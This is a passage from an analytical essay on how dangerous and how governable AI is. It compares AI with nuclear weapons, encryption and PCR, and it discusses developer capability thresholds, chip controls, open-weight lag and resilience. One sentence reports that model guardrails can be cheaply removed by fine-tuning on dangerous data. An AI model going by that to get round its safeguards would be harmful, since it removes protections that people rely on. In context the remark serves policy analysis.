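Particle accelerators show how much the spread of a technology depends on the movement of people. In the 1930s, Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early accelerator, but other laboratories often could not build one without help from someone who had worked at Berkeley. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate. The technology later spread through finished machines, and Dennis adds that companies can now buy a sophisticated accelerator for industrial use.

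Governments can influence the movement of people. Several British scientists worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, but the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the cooperation. When Britain tried to copy the plutonium bomb, its scientists therefore had to recreate work that their former colleagues could have shown them, and the project took longer than the original had.

Some of the difference between PCR and nuclear weapons comes from the technologies themselves, not from laws and training. Manufacturers could automate PCR because most of the skill lay in repeating a fairly standard procedure. Designing a nuclear weapon has been harder to standardise because designers have to judge how small changes will affect an explosion. But institutions also contributed to this difference. Thousands of laboratories could lawfully buy a PCR machine, which gave companies a reason to improve it, and no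 comparable open market exists for bomb-making equipment.

The features of a technology can explain why some skills are easier to transfer, and institutions can explain who gets the training and equipment. Both are needed to explain how a technology spreads, because the same rule has different effects on different technologies. A law that stops experienced specialists from working abroad could delay another country's bomb by years, but it would do little to stop a laboratory from using a PCR machine it had already bought.

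The effect of a rule can also change over time. MacKenzie and Spinardi expected a nuclear test ban to make designers rely more on computer simulations as experienced people retired. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, considers making the loss of expertise a deliberate aim of disarmament, alongside dismantling the organisations that support nuclear weapons and creating new rules. A government that wanted to rearm would then have to assemble new teams of experts as well as build new warheads.

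## Whether a general-purpose technology such as AI has a place in the ranking

Ritchie could suggest letting nuclear weapons expertise die out because few people outside weapons programmes need it. No government could let expertise in electrical engineering or computer programming die out. A general-purpose technology also has so many uses that it is hard to say how dangerous it is.

The Office of Technology Assessment could compare anthrax with a hydrogen bomb because it could describe a standard attack with each. Electricity and AI have no standard use. Their uses range from harmless to possibly catastrophic, and ranking them requires reducing that range to one number. For example, armies might use a weapon ten times a year, killing 100 people each time, while people use a tool a million times a year, harmlessly except for one use that kills 10,000. The weapon would rank higher by average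 deaths per use but lower by total deaths.

| Measure | Weapon | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per use | 100 | 0.01 |
| Deaths in the worst use | 100 | 10,000 |
| Deaths per year | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The weapon is ten thousand times deadlier than the tool in an average use, but the tool's worst case is a hundred times deadlier than the weapon's. Both measures are valid. A government that banned the tool would prevent one disaster but also 999,999 harmless uses, and a ranking by deaths leaves out that loss.

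In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), the computer scientist Masoud Makrehchi compares AI to nuclear technology in its worst possible outcomes and to the Industrial Revolution in its ordinary economic effects. He would govern most uses, such as coding assistants and customer service, with standards, audits and liability law. For extreme uses he wants stricter measures, including capability thresholds and international coordination. He argues by historical analogy and does not measure how likely the extremes are, but his division shows why a single rank for AI would be of little help to a regulator.

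Dasdan (2025) tries to give AI a single rank in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper that scores problems by how hard it is for rivals to cooperate on them. He concludes that governing "transformative AI breakthroughs" is orders of magnitude harder than governing nuclear weapons. But he gets one score partly by narrowing the subject to breakthroughs. His basic model also lets each actor choose only whether to cooperate, while a real developer can release one AI model, hold back another and sell a third with some functions switched off.

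### Electricity and encryption

Electricity would rank beside the atomic bomb if judged by its worst use, but far below a sword if judged by its typical use. Hickey (2024) notes in *The GPT Dilemma* that electricity made warships faster, improved their communications and helped them evade detection. It also powered the wartime plants that enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

A supporter of the ranking could reply that only the harm a technology does directly should count, so Hiroshima should not count against electricity. This argument is fairly convincing for electricity, which cannot be used as a source of bomb designs. It would be less convincing for AI if a model could supply the expertise an attacker lacked or carry out much of the attack itself.

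How easily electricity can be governed also depends on what it is used for. Building codes and product standards reduce the fires and shocks it causes at home, but no comparable rule keeps it out of weapons factories. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships but not the electrical equipment inside them.

Encryption is a closer parallel to AI, because it is also software and the US government tried to restrict it. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States long treated strong encryption as a munition, and American companies generally had to weaken the software they sold abroad. In the 1990s a common limit was a 40-bit key. Such a key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many.

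Key length gave regulators an unusually precise dividing line, but it measures how hard an encrypted message is to crack, not how much harm the message could do. A 128-bit key can protect a shopper's card number or a terrorist's plans. The mathematics was public, so foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves, and online shops needed it. In January 2000 the US government dropped most of its restrictions on ordinary commercial products.

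The government may have given up its controls partly because encryption kills nobody directly, which would support the view that destructive power determines how governable a technology is. But the same government had listed encryption alongside weapons for decades. Software companies had also lobbied against the controls, and programmers had challenged them in court on free-speech grounds. It is unclear how much each of these causes contributed, but the case shows that a precise technical limit can fail when the underlying knowledge is public and honest users want strong encryption.

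### Von Neumann's argument that useful and harmful techniques are inseparable

The mathematician John von Neumann had already generalised this problem in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), an essay for the magazine *Fortune*. He had worked on the atomic bomb and was then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He argued that the crisis came from technology's relation to geography and politics, not from accidents, human error or a particularly destructive invention. In his view, the more useful a technique is, the more destabilising it can be.

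His argument against banning dangerous technologies runs roughly as follows:

1. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs".
2. Attempts to separate secret military science from open science succeed only briefly, for perhaps five years, and a division into useful and harmful subjects would probably dissolve within ten.
3. Brief success may be enough for military secrecy, but a ban has to last.
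4. Because the harmful techniques are close at hand and have military value, states gain by breaking the ban, so someone would have to enforce it worldwide.
5. An authority strong enough to do that could exist only if states had already solved the international problems that made the ban necessary.

Von Neumann also thought that prohibition went against the whole spirit of the industrial age, and that people would accept it only after the disasters they feared had already happened. His example of a technology still to come was climate control. A thin layer of coloured matter on polar ice would make the ice absorb more sunlight and melt, and the knowledge needed to do this for the benefit of farmers would also be useful in climatic warfare. The only general remedy he offered was patience, flexibility and a long series of small, correct decisions.

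The later history of nuclear technology counts against von Neumann's claim that any separation fails within ten years. Inspectors have checked civilian nuclear material under the nonproliferation treaty for more than half a century. But they count uranium and plutonium, whereas von Neumann was writing about techniques, and the techniques of nuclear physics did spread. His argument is therefore strongest for technologies that consist mostly of knowledge.

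The difficulty of separating peaceful from hostile technology also applies more to bans on techniques than to bans on uses. A treaty opened for signature in 1977 prohibits hostile modification of the environment but expressly does not restrict peaceful modification. States therefore did not have to decide which techniques were dangerous, only agree not to use them against each other. This was easy to agree to because no state had a climate weapon worth giving up.

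Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that nuclear technology has a dividing line between peaceful and harmful uses, which von Neumann thought impossible, and that AI does not. A nuclear power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel, so a supplier can offer a country reactors and fuel on condition that it does neither. No setting or narrow capability separates a peaceful AI system from a harmful one. A system that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and one that writes a company's mass emails could also write disinformation.

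Enrichment to bomb grade and the extraction of plutonium are not unique to bomb-making, so the line between making bombs and other uses of nuclear technology is less sharp than that claim suggests. Submarine reactors can use highly enriched uranium, and some countries have put recovered plutonium back into power stations. Enrichment is also a matter of degree, and Iran stopped at 60 per cent. Physics determines part of the line, but governments chose the level of enrichment at which to start worrying, and they wrote the rules that make crossing it suspicious.

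### The case against the nuclear framework

Michael Horowitz, whose theory of how armies adopt innovations appeared earlier, and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have made the fullest argument that AI does not belong beside nuclear weapons. They published it in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), and it rests on three premises:

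- AI is general, whereas the most important international use of nuclear technology is the bomb;
- AI has no excludable input comparable to plutonium or enriched uranium;
- the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not.

Some writers describe the nuclear nonproliferation system as essentially an export cartel. Like any cartel, it works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. These writers think export controls can delay the spread of AI but cannot stop it.

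Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and that fears about the bomb influence arguments about it. In their view, AI is not a weapon, and most of its uses will be commercial or will support military decisions. They accept that it might help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction, but were unsure in June 2025 whether this danger was real or hypothetical. They add that training more physicists also helps countries acquire such weapons, yet nobody regulates doctorates the way weapons are regulated.

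If an AI model had a physicist's dangerous knowledge, governments would have more reason to restrict access to it than to restrict degrees, so the comparison with doctorates is incomplete. A physicist takes years to train, works for one employer at a time and can refuse to help, while a developer can run a model for millions of people at once.

The claim about strategic value is right in one important way, since even an old, crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner. But if the value of nuclear weapons depended only on whether a state had them, the superpowers would have had no reason to build 70,000 warheads. States can also reach agreements on weapons whose value rises gradually with performance. The naval treaties, for example, limited the tonnage and design of warships. If AI is similar, limits on it would probably have to be a matter of degree and would need updating often.

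Horowitz and Kahn concede that a future superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make the value of AI more like that of nuclear weapons. They call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Someone who expects superintelligence soon could accept everything they write about present systems and still want nuclear-style controls.

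They do not conclude that AI is ungovernable. They prefer to work through institutions that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the international bodies for civil aviation and telecommunications. Klyman and Piliero likewise want states to restrict behaviour where they cannot contain the technology. Their examples include Presidents Obama and Xi's 2015 pledge not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, and the American–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted how warships manoeuvred near each other without limiting the ships themselves.

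### Vaynman and Volpe's forecast for military AI

Vaynman and Volpe also recommend managing behaviour, because they expect limits on military AI to fail. They predict that military AI will be hard to distinguish from civilian AI, since any sign of its purpose will lie deep in the code, so inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings. But they expect governments to refuse, because armed forces and companies will build AI into so many other things that this access could expose unrelated weapons and commercial secrets. They acknowledge that under rules about behaviour, other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

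The study's evidence is thinner for AI than for weapons. Its 29 cases are limited to weapons and the vehicles that carry them, which would exclude AI as a whole. Its forecast for AI therefore extends a theory about weapons to a broader kind of technology, using the failures to govern drones and cyber weapons as the closest comparison.

Hickey, who was at OpenAI when he wrote, uses their theory but applies it separately to four parts of a model's development: its inputs, its capabilities, the systems people build with it and how they deploy them. All four are ambiguous, to different degrees. Because the models are general, people can easily convert them to other uses. A model trained to help with medical diagnosis could help to sort casualties on a battlefield, and one that answers customers' questions could analyse intelligence.

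Deployment can involve more visible work. An army may have to connect the model to military hardware, test it for combat and make it compatible with existing defence systems. The longer this work takes, the better other states can tell what the army is doing. Hickey also suggests that AI could help analysts recognise military activity, but could equally flood them with false information. If he is right, military AI could be very ambiguous as a trained model but less so as part of a particular weapon, and giving it a single position in Vaynman and Volpe's table would hide that difference.

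### What the nuclear analogy can still do

The political scientist Sophia Hatz thinks that critics of the nuclear analogy often hold it to a standard it does not have to meet. Her paper *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of these works concede large differences between the technologies, but Hatz finds that the analogy serves at least three purposes that do not require the two to be alike.

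The nuclear field supplies concepts for analyzing AI, such as deterrence and the security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself alarm the other. In one analysis that combined the security dilemma with models of patent races, investment in safety could sometimes increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

The philosopher Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the wartime atomic bomb project and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system. He thinks that even with security like that at Los Alamos, the main ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for the research. His argument applies as long as AI developers have secrets worth stealing, even if AI is not destructive in the way a bomb is.

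Hatz also wants to open bold proposals to discussion. If the American government could seriously propose international ownership of uranium in 1946, as it did in the Baruch Plan, people can at least consider international control of the most advanced AI. The plan failed, so it is a precedent only for proposing such control.

This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it is less useful as evidence that the analogy leads to good policy. Hatz included only works that drew on the nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, so her sample would mostly exclude researchers who considered the comparison and found it unhelpful. Her argument also does not show that AI belongs in the ranking. A policymaker can learn from the Baruch Plan without knowing whether AI is more destructive than a hydrogen bomb, so Hatz and the two critics could all be largely right.

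### Ranking applications or inputs instead

Anyone who wants to keep the ranking could rank AI's applications instead of AI as a whole. Using AI to choose targets for a missile is more dangerous than using it to recommend films. Horowitz and Kahn point out that many applications, from bank loans to weapons testing, already have a regulator. Hatz similarly finds that proposals in the research on arms control for military AI often focus on specific, well-defined capabilities.

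Ranking AI by application works best when the harmful application needs something besides the model. A bank needs a licence and an air force needs aircraft, so a government knows whom to regulate. It works badly when one person can make a general model harmful by typing a different request. When American researchers had their drug-design software propose likely poisons, they mainly changed what they asked it to look for, and its application shifted from medicine to chemical weapons in an afternoon.

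Ranking inputs avoids this problem because the inputs exist before anyone chooses a use. Hickey lists data, algorithms and computing power, and thinks computing power offers the best chance of telling civilian from military work. But a computer that models the climate can also run military simulations. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item of dual-use nuclear equipment on an international control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

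If those figures are a fair guide, they are evidence of how controllable AI is, but not of how destructive it is, since a scarce chip can train a harmless model. Ranking AI by its inputs could therefore place it on the scale of controllability but not on the scale of destructive power. Even its place on the first scale depends on whether chips really are an excludable input.

### The developers' capability thresholds

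The companies that build the most advanced AI models have settled on ranking the models' capabilities by level. They test a model, decide how dangerous its abilities are in a field, and apply stronger safeguards above a threshold. One model can be at different levels for cyberattacks and biology, so the companies do not have to give it a single rating for destructive power.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had two main levels, "High" for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" for models that could create unprecedented ones. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI (2026) designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level.

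Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets one threshold for AI that could help with known chemical and biological weapons and a more serious one for AI that could help with novel ones. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached the threshold for novel weapons.

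The distinction between known and novel weapons does not rank them by deaths. Anthrax is a known weapon, and it had the highest possible death toll in the Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 comparison, while a new nerve agent used in one building might kill a few dozen people. One sensible reason to treat novel weapons as worse is that doctors may have no vaccine or test for a new germ, and its worst case could exceed anything in the 1993 estimates. But that is a judgement about defences and what might be possible, and nobody can infer it from a model's test results.

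OpenAI's levels refer to harm more directly, but evaluators still have to infer the harm from tests of a model's skills by predicting how people would use those skills. A test might show that a model can find a serious flaw in a well-defended computer system, but how many people this would hurt depends on who uses the model, what the system controls and how quickly someone fixes the flaw.

A simple calculation shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose an attack would do harm *D* if it succeeded, and that a model raises the attacker's chance of success from *p₀* to *p₁*. The harm that the model adds to each attempt is, on average:

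*(p₁ − p₀) × D*

Test performance alone can put dangers in the wrong order. In an invented example, a model that raises the chance of success from 1 to 50 per cent for an attack that would kill 1,000 people adds 490 expected deaths. A model that raises the chance from 1 to only 3 per cent for an attack that would kill 100,000 adds 2,000. An evaluator would see a huge improvement in the first case and might miss the one in the second.

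The formula also explains why Anthropic mentions the attacker's resources. A state laboratory that would probably succeed anyway gains little from a model's advice, while a group that has money but lacks one crucial skill might gain a great deal. Capability levels are therefore closer to destructive power per actor than to the power of a weapon. They are mostly estimates of how much a model helps an attacker, and the number of people who would try an attack has to be estimated separately.

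Uncertainty also affects the levels. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* in February 2026 that it was treating the model as High for cybersecurity as a precaution. This is prudent, but a precautionary level depends partly on what the tests could not rule out, so two companies with the same results could assign different levels if one tolerated more doubt. American and Soviet negotiators also had to decide how much doubt to accept when they argued over seven inspections or three. The AI companies also set the thresholds and judge their own models against them, and they have a commercial interest in the result.

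### Selling one model at two levels

A threshold is useful only if crossing it leads to some action. Withholding the whole model would mean giving up its ordinary uses. OpenAI instead released a version of Astra that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions.

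A company can do this because customers normally use such a model on the company's computers, through accounts it can monitor and close. The main difficulty is deciding what to refuse, because someone who wants to repair a flaw in a hospital's network may begin with the same question as someone who wants to exploit it. Giving selected testers fuller access partly avoids this problem, because the company can judge the person instead of the request, but careful defenders who aren't selected have to use the weaker version.

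The arrangement resembles the "denatured" fuel of the 1946 atomic plan, which contained a protective additive that a complex plant could remove. Removing an AI model's safeguards can be much easier than removing that additive, if someone has the model itself. Klyman and Piliero write that a user can cheaply strip out common guardrails by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further, on dangerous data. They also noted in 2024 that many models only one generation behind the best were free to download.

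A developer can therefore sell one model at two levels of access as long as it controls the model, but the restriction loses much of its value once an open-weight model can do the same things. Until then, how much harm a customer could do with Astra depends on the permissions OpenAI has given them, so two people using the same underlying model can have very different destructive power. These permissions would not restrict someone who stole the model's parameters, who could use it without an account.

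## Restricting access to advanced AI or preparing for its spread

Someone who steals a model's parameters can skip the training, but training a comparable model from scratch takes thousands of specialised chips. Most proposals to restrict advanced AI therefore start with compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models and the chips that supply it. Supporters hope that controlling chips can limit the spread of advanced AI, as controlling enriched uranium limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Opponents expect dangerous capabilities to spread anyway, and want governments to invest in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harmful uses of a technology once it has spread.

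### Compute as an excludable input

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why compute is easier to control than the other things that go into AI:

- it is detectable, because a large cluster contains tens of thousands of chips and can draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes;
- it is excludable, because a user has to own chips or rent them, and the owner can cut a user off;
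- it is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their speed;
- its supply chain is concentrated, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

They also rate data, algorithms, skilled people and the finished model on the same features:

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Concentration of supply |
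|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements, like Tucker's scores for chemical and biological technologies, but the contrast between compute and a trained model is convincing. A trained model is a file that someone can hide or copy, so controls on compute are most useful before training finishes.

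Restricting access to chips remains somewhat useful after a model has been trained, because running the model also takes chips. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a single copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, while a popular service needs thousands. A shortage could therefore stop a state from running a stolen model at a large scale, but it would barely hinder a criminal group that needed only one copy.

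Governments could require cloud companies to report large training runs, keep an international register of chips, or limit how many chips can work together. Sastry and colleagues describe these options but do not all endorse them. They warn that some small, specialised models may be dangerous without much compute, and that control over chips could concentrate power. A government that finds a data centre also needs the owner's records to know what is being trained there, and most data centres do a good deal of work unrelated to AI.

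### Smuggled and rented chips

Chips are excludable only if somebody stops the wrong people from getting them. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) gives examples of buyers trying to get round the rules. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging they had misled the manufacturers Dell and Supermicro about where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips were going. Reuters reviewed more than fifty Chinese tender documents and found at least eleven organisations that had sought to use restricted chips through cloud services.

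These two examples are thin evidence. The Singapore charges were allegations, and neither example shows how many chips got through. Dodge and Hochberg also disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of their article that contains them.

Smuggling and renting chips need different remedies, however. Customs officers can look for smuggled servers, but a rented chip never crosses a border, so cloud companies would have to check who their customers are. A chip's physical form makes both kinds of control possible, but governments still have to write the rules and pay people to enforce them. Dodge and Hochberg think enforcement is far too weak. They cite estimates that the Western hold on the main chokepoints has a half-life of five to ten years, and expect the longer figure only with strict controls.

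### Falling training costs

Smuggling gives an outsider more chips, while better algorithms reduce the number it needs. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat a model's performance as a function of spending on compute:

*p = f(i)*

Here *p* is performance, such as accuracy on a test, and *i* is the investment in dollars. As chips and algorithms improve, the same investment produces better performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. A given level of performance also costs less, so more people can afford it. They call this the access effect.

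Training a system to classify the images in a standard test with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a nearly fourfold fall each year. At that rate, a capability that cost $100 million would cost $1 million after about three and a half years. Image recognition is only a rough guide to today's language models, but the cost of an early language model fell at a similar rate. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

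Falling costs let smaller developers match today's leading models and let leading developers build more capable ones. Suppose a leading developer spends $640 million on a model, a smaller one can spend $10 million, and the cost of a given model falls fourfold each year. In three years, the smaller developer can match the leader's present model, while the leader's $640 million will buy a model that would cost about $41 billion today. Rules for the largest training runs would still cover the leader, but they would not keep today's capability from the smaller developer.

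In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global "pause button" that would block training runs above a compute threshold through licensing, sales tracking and limits built into chips. They concede that more efficient training would soon make any fixed threshold outdated, and suggest that experts revise it regularly.

Each reduction in a compute threshold would bring more computers under the rules. Pilz and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed for image recognition halved every nine months. At that rate, a threshold would have to fall to a sixteenth of its original level within three years to keep covering the same capability. Cheaper chips would also let more people reach the lower threshold.

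### The frontier and a fixed capability

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner separates two aims that people often confuse, which she calls frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. With the first, a government wants to limit who can build the most advanced models at any given time. With the second, it wants to keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox in a garage, away from terrorists for good.

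Export controls could help with frontier targets, since few organisations can assemble hundreds of thousands of leading chips, but they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. Toner imagines a gradual version of Bostrom's "easy nukes", in which the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb keeps falling. Inspectors would begin with mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

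Toner still thinks AI misuse could be catastrophic, and she favours limited delays if defenders use the time. She calls the period before a foreseeable capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Developers could lengthen it by holding back open versions of their most advanced models, and researchers could do so by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. For example, if hospitals needed eighteen months to replace their old software, and open models matched the most advanced ones after six, the hospitals would need a year's warning before any model had the capability.

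### How far open-weight models lag behind

The best available measure of this delay is how far open-weight models lag behind the leading closed models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January on its index of general capability. The average gap in scores was eight points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

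AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a similar estimate for cyber skills in July. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer exercises in simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open models.

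Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the organisation's other estimates, including a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

| Test | Date of estimate | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
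| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The tests differ too much to show whether the lag is growing or shrinking overall, and they may also understate it. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's index, the real lag in May would have been nearly eight months. But the analysis also notes that some companies that host open models run them badly, which could make the gap look bigger than it is. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, standard tests also use simple set-ups instead of the tools that developers train their models to work with.

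Defenders also can't infer from a lag in months how much weaker an open model is. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The lag could still be short if the frontier is moving quickly. In April 2026, AISI had seen some of its largest ever jumps in cyber capability from two closed models. If the lag stays at about six months, a jump like that gives defenders a large advantage for only that long.

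These figures are strong evidence that the restrictions in force in 2026 did little to delay the spread of advanced AI, but weaker evidence about stricter restrictions. American export controls were already in place, so nobody can observe how short the lag would have been without them, and governments had not tried to ban powerful open-weight models worldwide.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

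Governments that wanted to go further would need to check on each other. Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let a joint technical body examine records of how the chips were used. The agreement would give each side some warning of what the other was building, but it would not cap anything.

To check that a run stayed below the threshold, monitors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. The same information could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, which sites do national security work and how a company trains its best models. Daley thinks this could set off a feedback loop:

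1. The inspected country worries about its secrets and restricts the data that it provides.
2. The restricted data leaves more doubt about whether it is complying.
3. Domestic opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks require more access, so the original worry grows.

AI makes it harder to verify compliance without exposing secrets, because software that is better at detecting violations is also better at inferring secrets. Even brief summaries of chip use could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments if a rival combined them with satellite images, electricity data and job advertisements. A country also has to consider what a rival might learn by analyzing stored data with future software.

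Coe and Vaynman describe a limit on how much access a state can safely allow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitors need ten reports a month to detect cheating and the inspected country can safely provide twelve. Better software then lets the monitors detect cheating from six reports, but it also lets them work out military secrets from five. The deal becomes impossible because the country can no longer safely provide the six reports the monitors need. If uncovering the secrets took eight reports instead, the deal would survive.

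Daley shows that stronger monitoring can prevent agreement, but not that it usually will. He gives no example of the whole loop occurring, and the "managed access" that reassured chemical companies is a partial counterexample. He wants something similar for compute, which he calls "filterability", that would let the inspected side verify what the monitors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow tasks, but Daley regards it as conjecture that this would work against a determined state.

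His agreement also requires both countries to want it. If one expects a small lead in AI to become permanent, advance warning mainly helps its rival. Monitoring must also detect a prohibited training run before anyone copies the finished model. Even then, compute would not be a permanent guide to capability, because some models now improve by doing more computation when they answer a question, without a new training run.

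### The case for denying chips without a treaty

Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies, reject any such agreement. They argue that American law would force American companies to comply while China cheated, and that China, which is behind, would gain from slowing everyone down. They also think AI is unsuited to arms control because inspectors would have no stockpile of weapons to count. They want the United States to deny China chips, cloud access, software and expertise without asking for its consent.

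Denial has an advantage over a treaty because it does not require a rival to open its data centres, but it still requires much of the same information. Dodge and Hochberg want to control even the chips already in circulation, and the United States could hardly do that without knowing where they are.

They also choose their historical examples selectively. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and poor Soviet compliance, but not the missile limits that each superpower could check through its own intelligence. They acknowledge that the victors of the First World War knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to respond. Export controls also require the will to respond to violations, including from allies whose companies want to sell to China.

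Denial may also give China a stronger reason to develop its own chips, as the American monopoly on the bomb gave other countries a reason to build their own. Denial is a weak defence against terrorists, who can download a model somebody else has trained.

### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should focus mainly on limiting the harm AI can do once people have it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that harmful requests to a model often cannot be distinguished from harmless ones. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be selling shoes or trying to steal passwords. The recipient's email filter, browser and security training can still stop the theft, whether a person or a machine wrote the email.

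They also think restriction is hard to enforce. The techniques for building AI are widely known, training keeps getting cheaper, and malicious actors can ignore licensing rules. They mainly object that restriction is brittle. If a society's safety depends on keeping a few models secret, one leak or efficiency breakthrough can remove the whole defence. Restriction may also leave everyone relying on the same few models, so that one flaw affects everyone, much as worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

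Suppose that one society relies on a single access control that stops 97 per cent of attacks, while another has five defences that each stop half of the attacks that reach them. The five defences together also stop about 97 per cent. If one of them fails, about 6 per cent of attacks get through, whereas every attack gets through if the single access control fails. This comparison assumes that the defences fail independently, but a much more capable AI model might help an attacker defeat several at once.

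In May 2026, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that the risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well a society has prepared. They said this argument does not rely on their better-known forecast that AI will change the economy slowly.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, and they became a standard part of defence, partly because defenders know more about their own systems than attackers do. But Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI.

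For biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. Screening and tracking would also help against attackers who never use AI, and would target the steps that Ouagrham-Gormley and others found difficult, such as getting the right equipment and learning to use it.

They do not oppose every restriction. They call export controls on chips modest and accept that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run. But they worry that if the first restrictions gain only a few months, a government that relies on them will want further restrictions. It might then have to restrict open-weight models, require approval for new releases and control what researchers can publish, and do so again for the next powerful technology.

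Resilience also requires institutions, probably more of them than restriction does. An American president can restrict a few AI companies by executive order, but protecting thousands of hospitals and water systems requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this and has done little so far. Although restrictions may be brittle, this is a serious weakness in their plan, because the defences won't protect anyone without funding.

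Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives governments a self-interested reason to pay for preparation. Drawing on Perrow's theory of accidents, he expects AI failures to become routine, so a country's net gain from AI will depend on how much those failures cost it. Suppose that two countries each gain $100 billion a year from AI. The first loses $40 billion a year to accidents and misuse. The second starts a year later but loses only $20 billion a year. Four years after the first country starts, their total net gains are equal, and the second then pulls ahead. These numbers are invented, and Jackson's own scenarios are hypothetical, but the argument could appeal to officials who care more about competition with China than about safety.

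### Harms that may outrun defences

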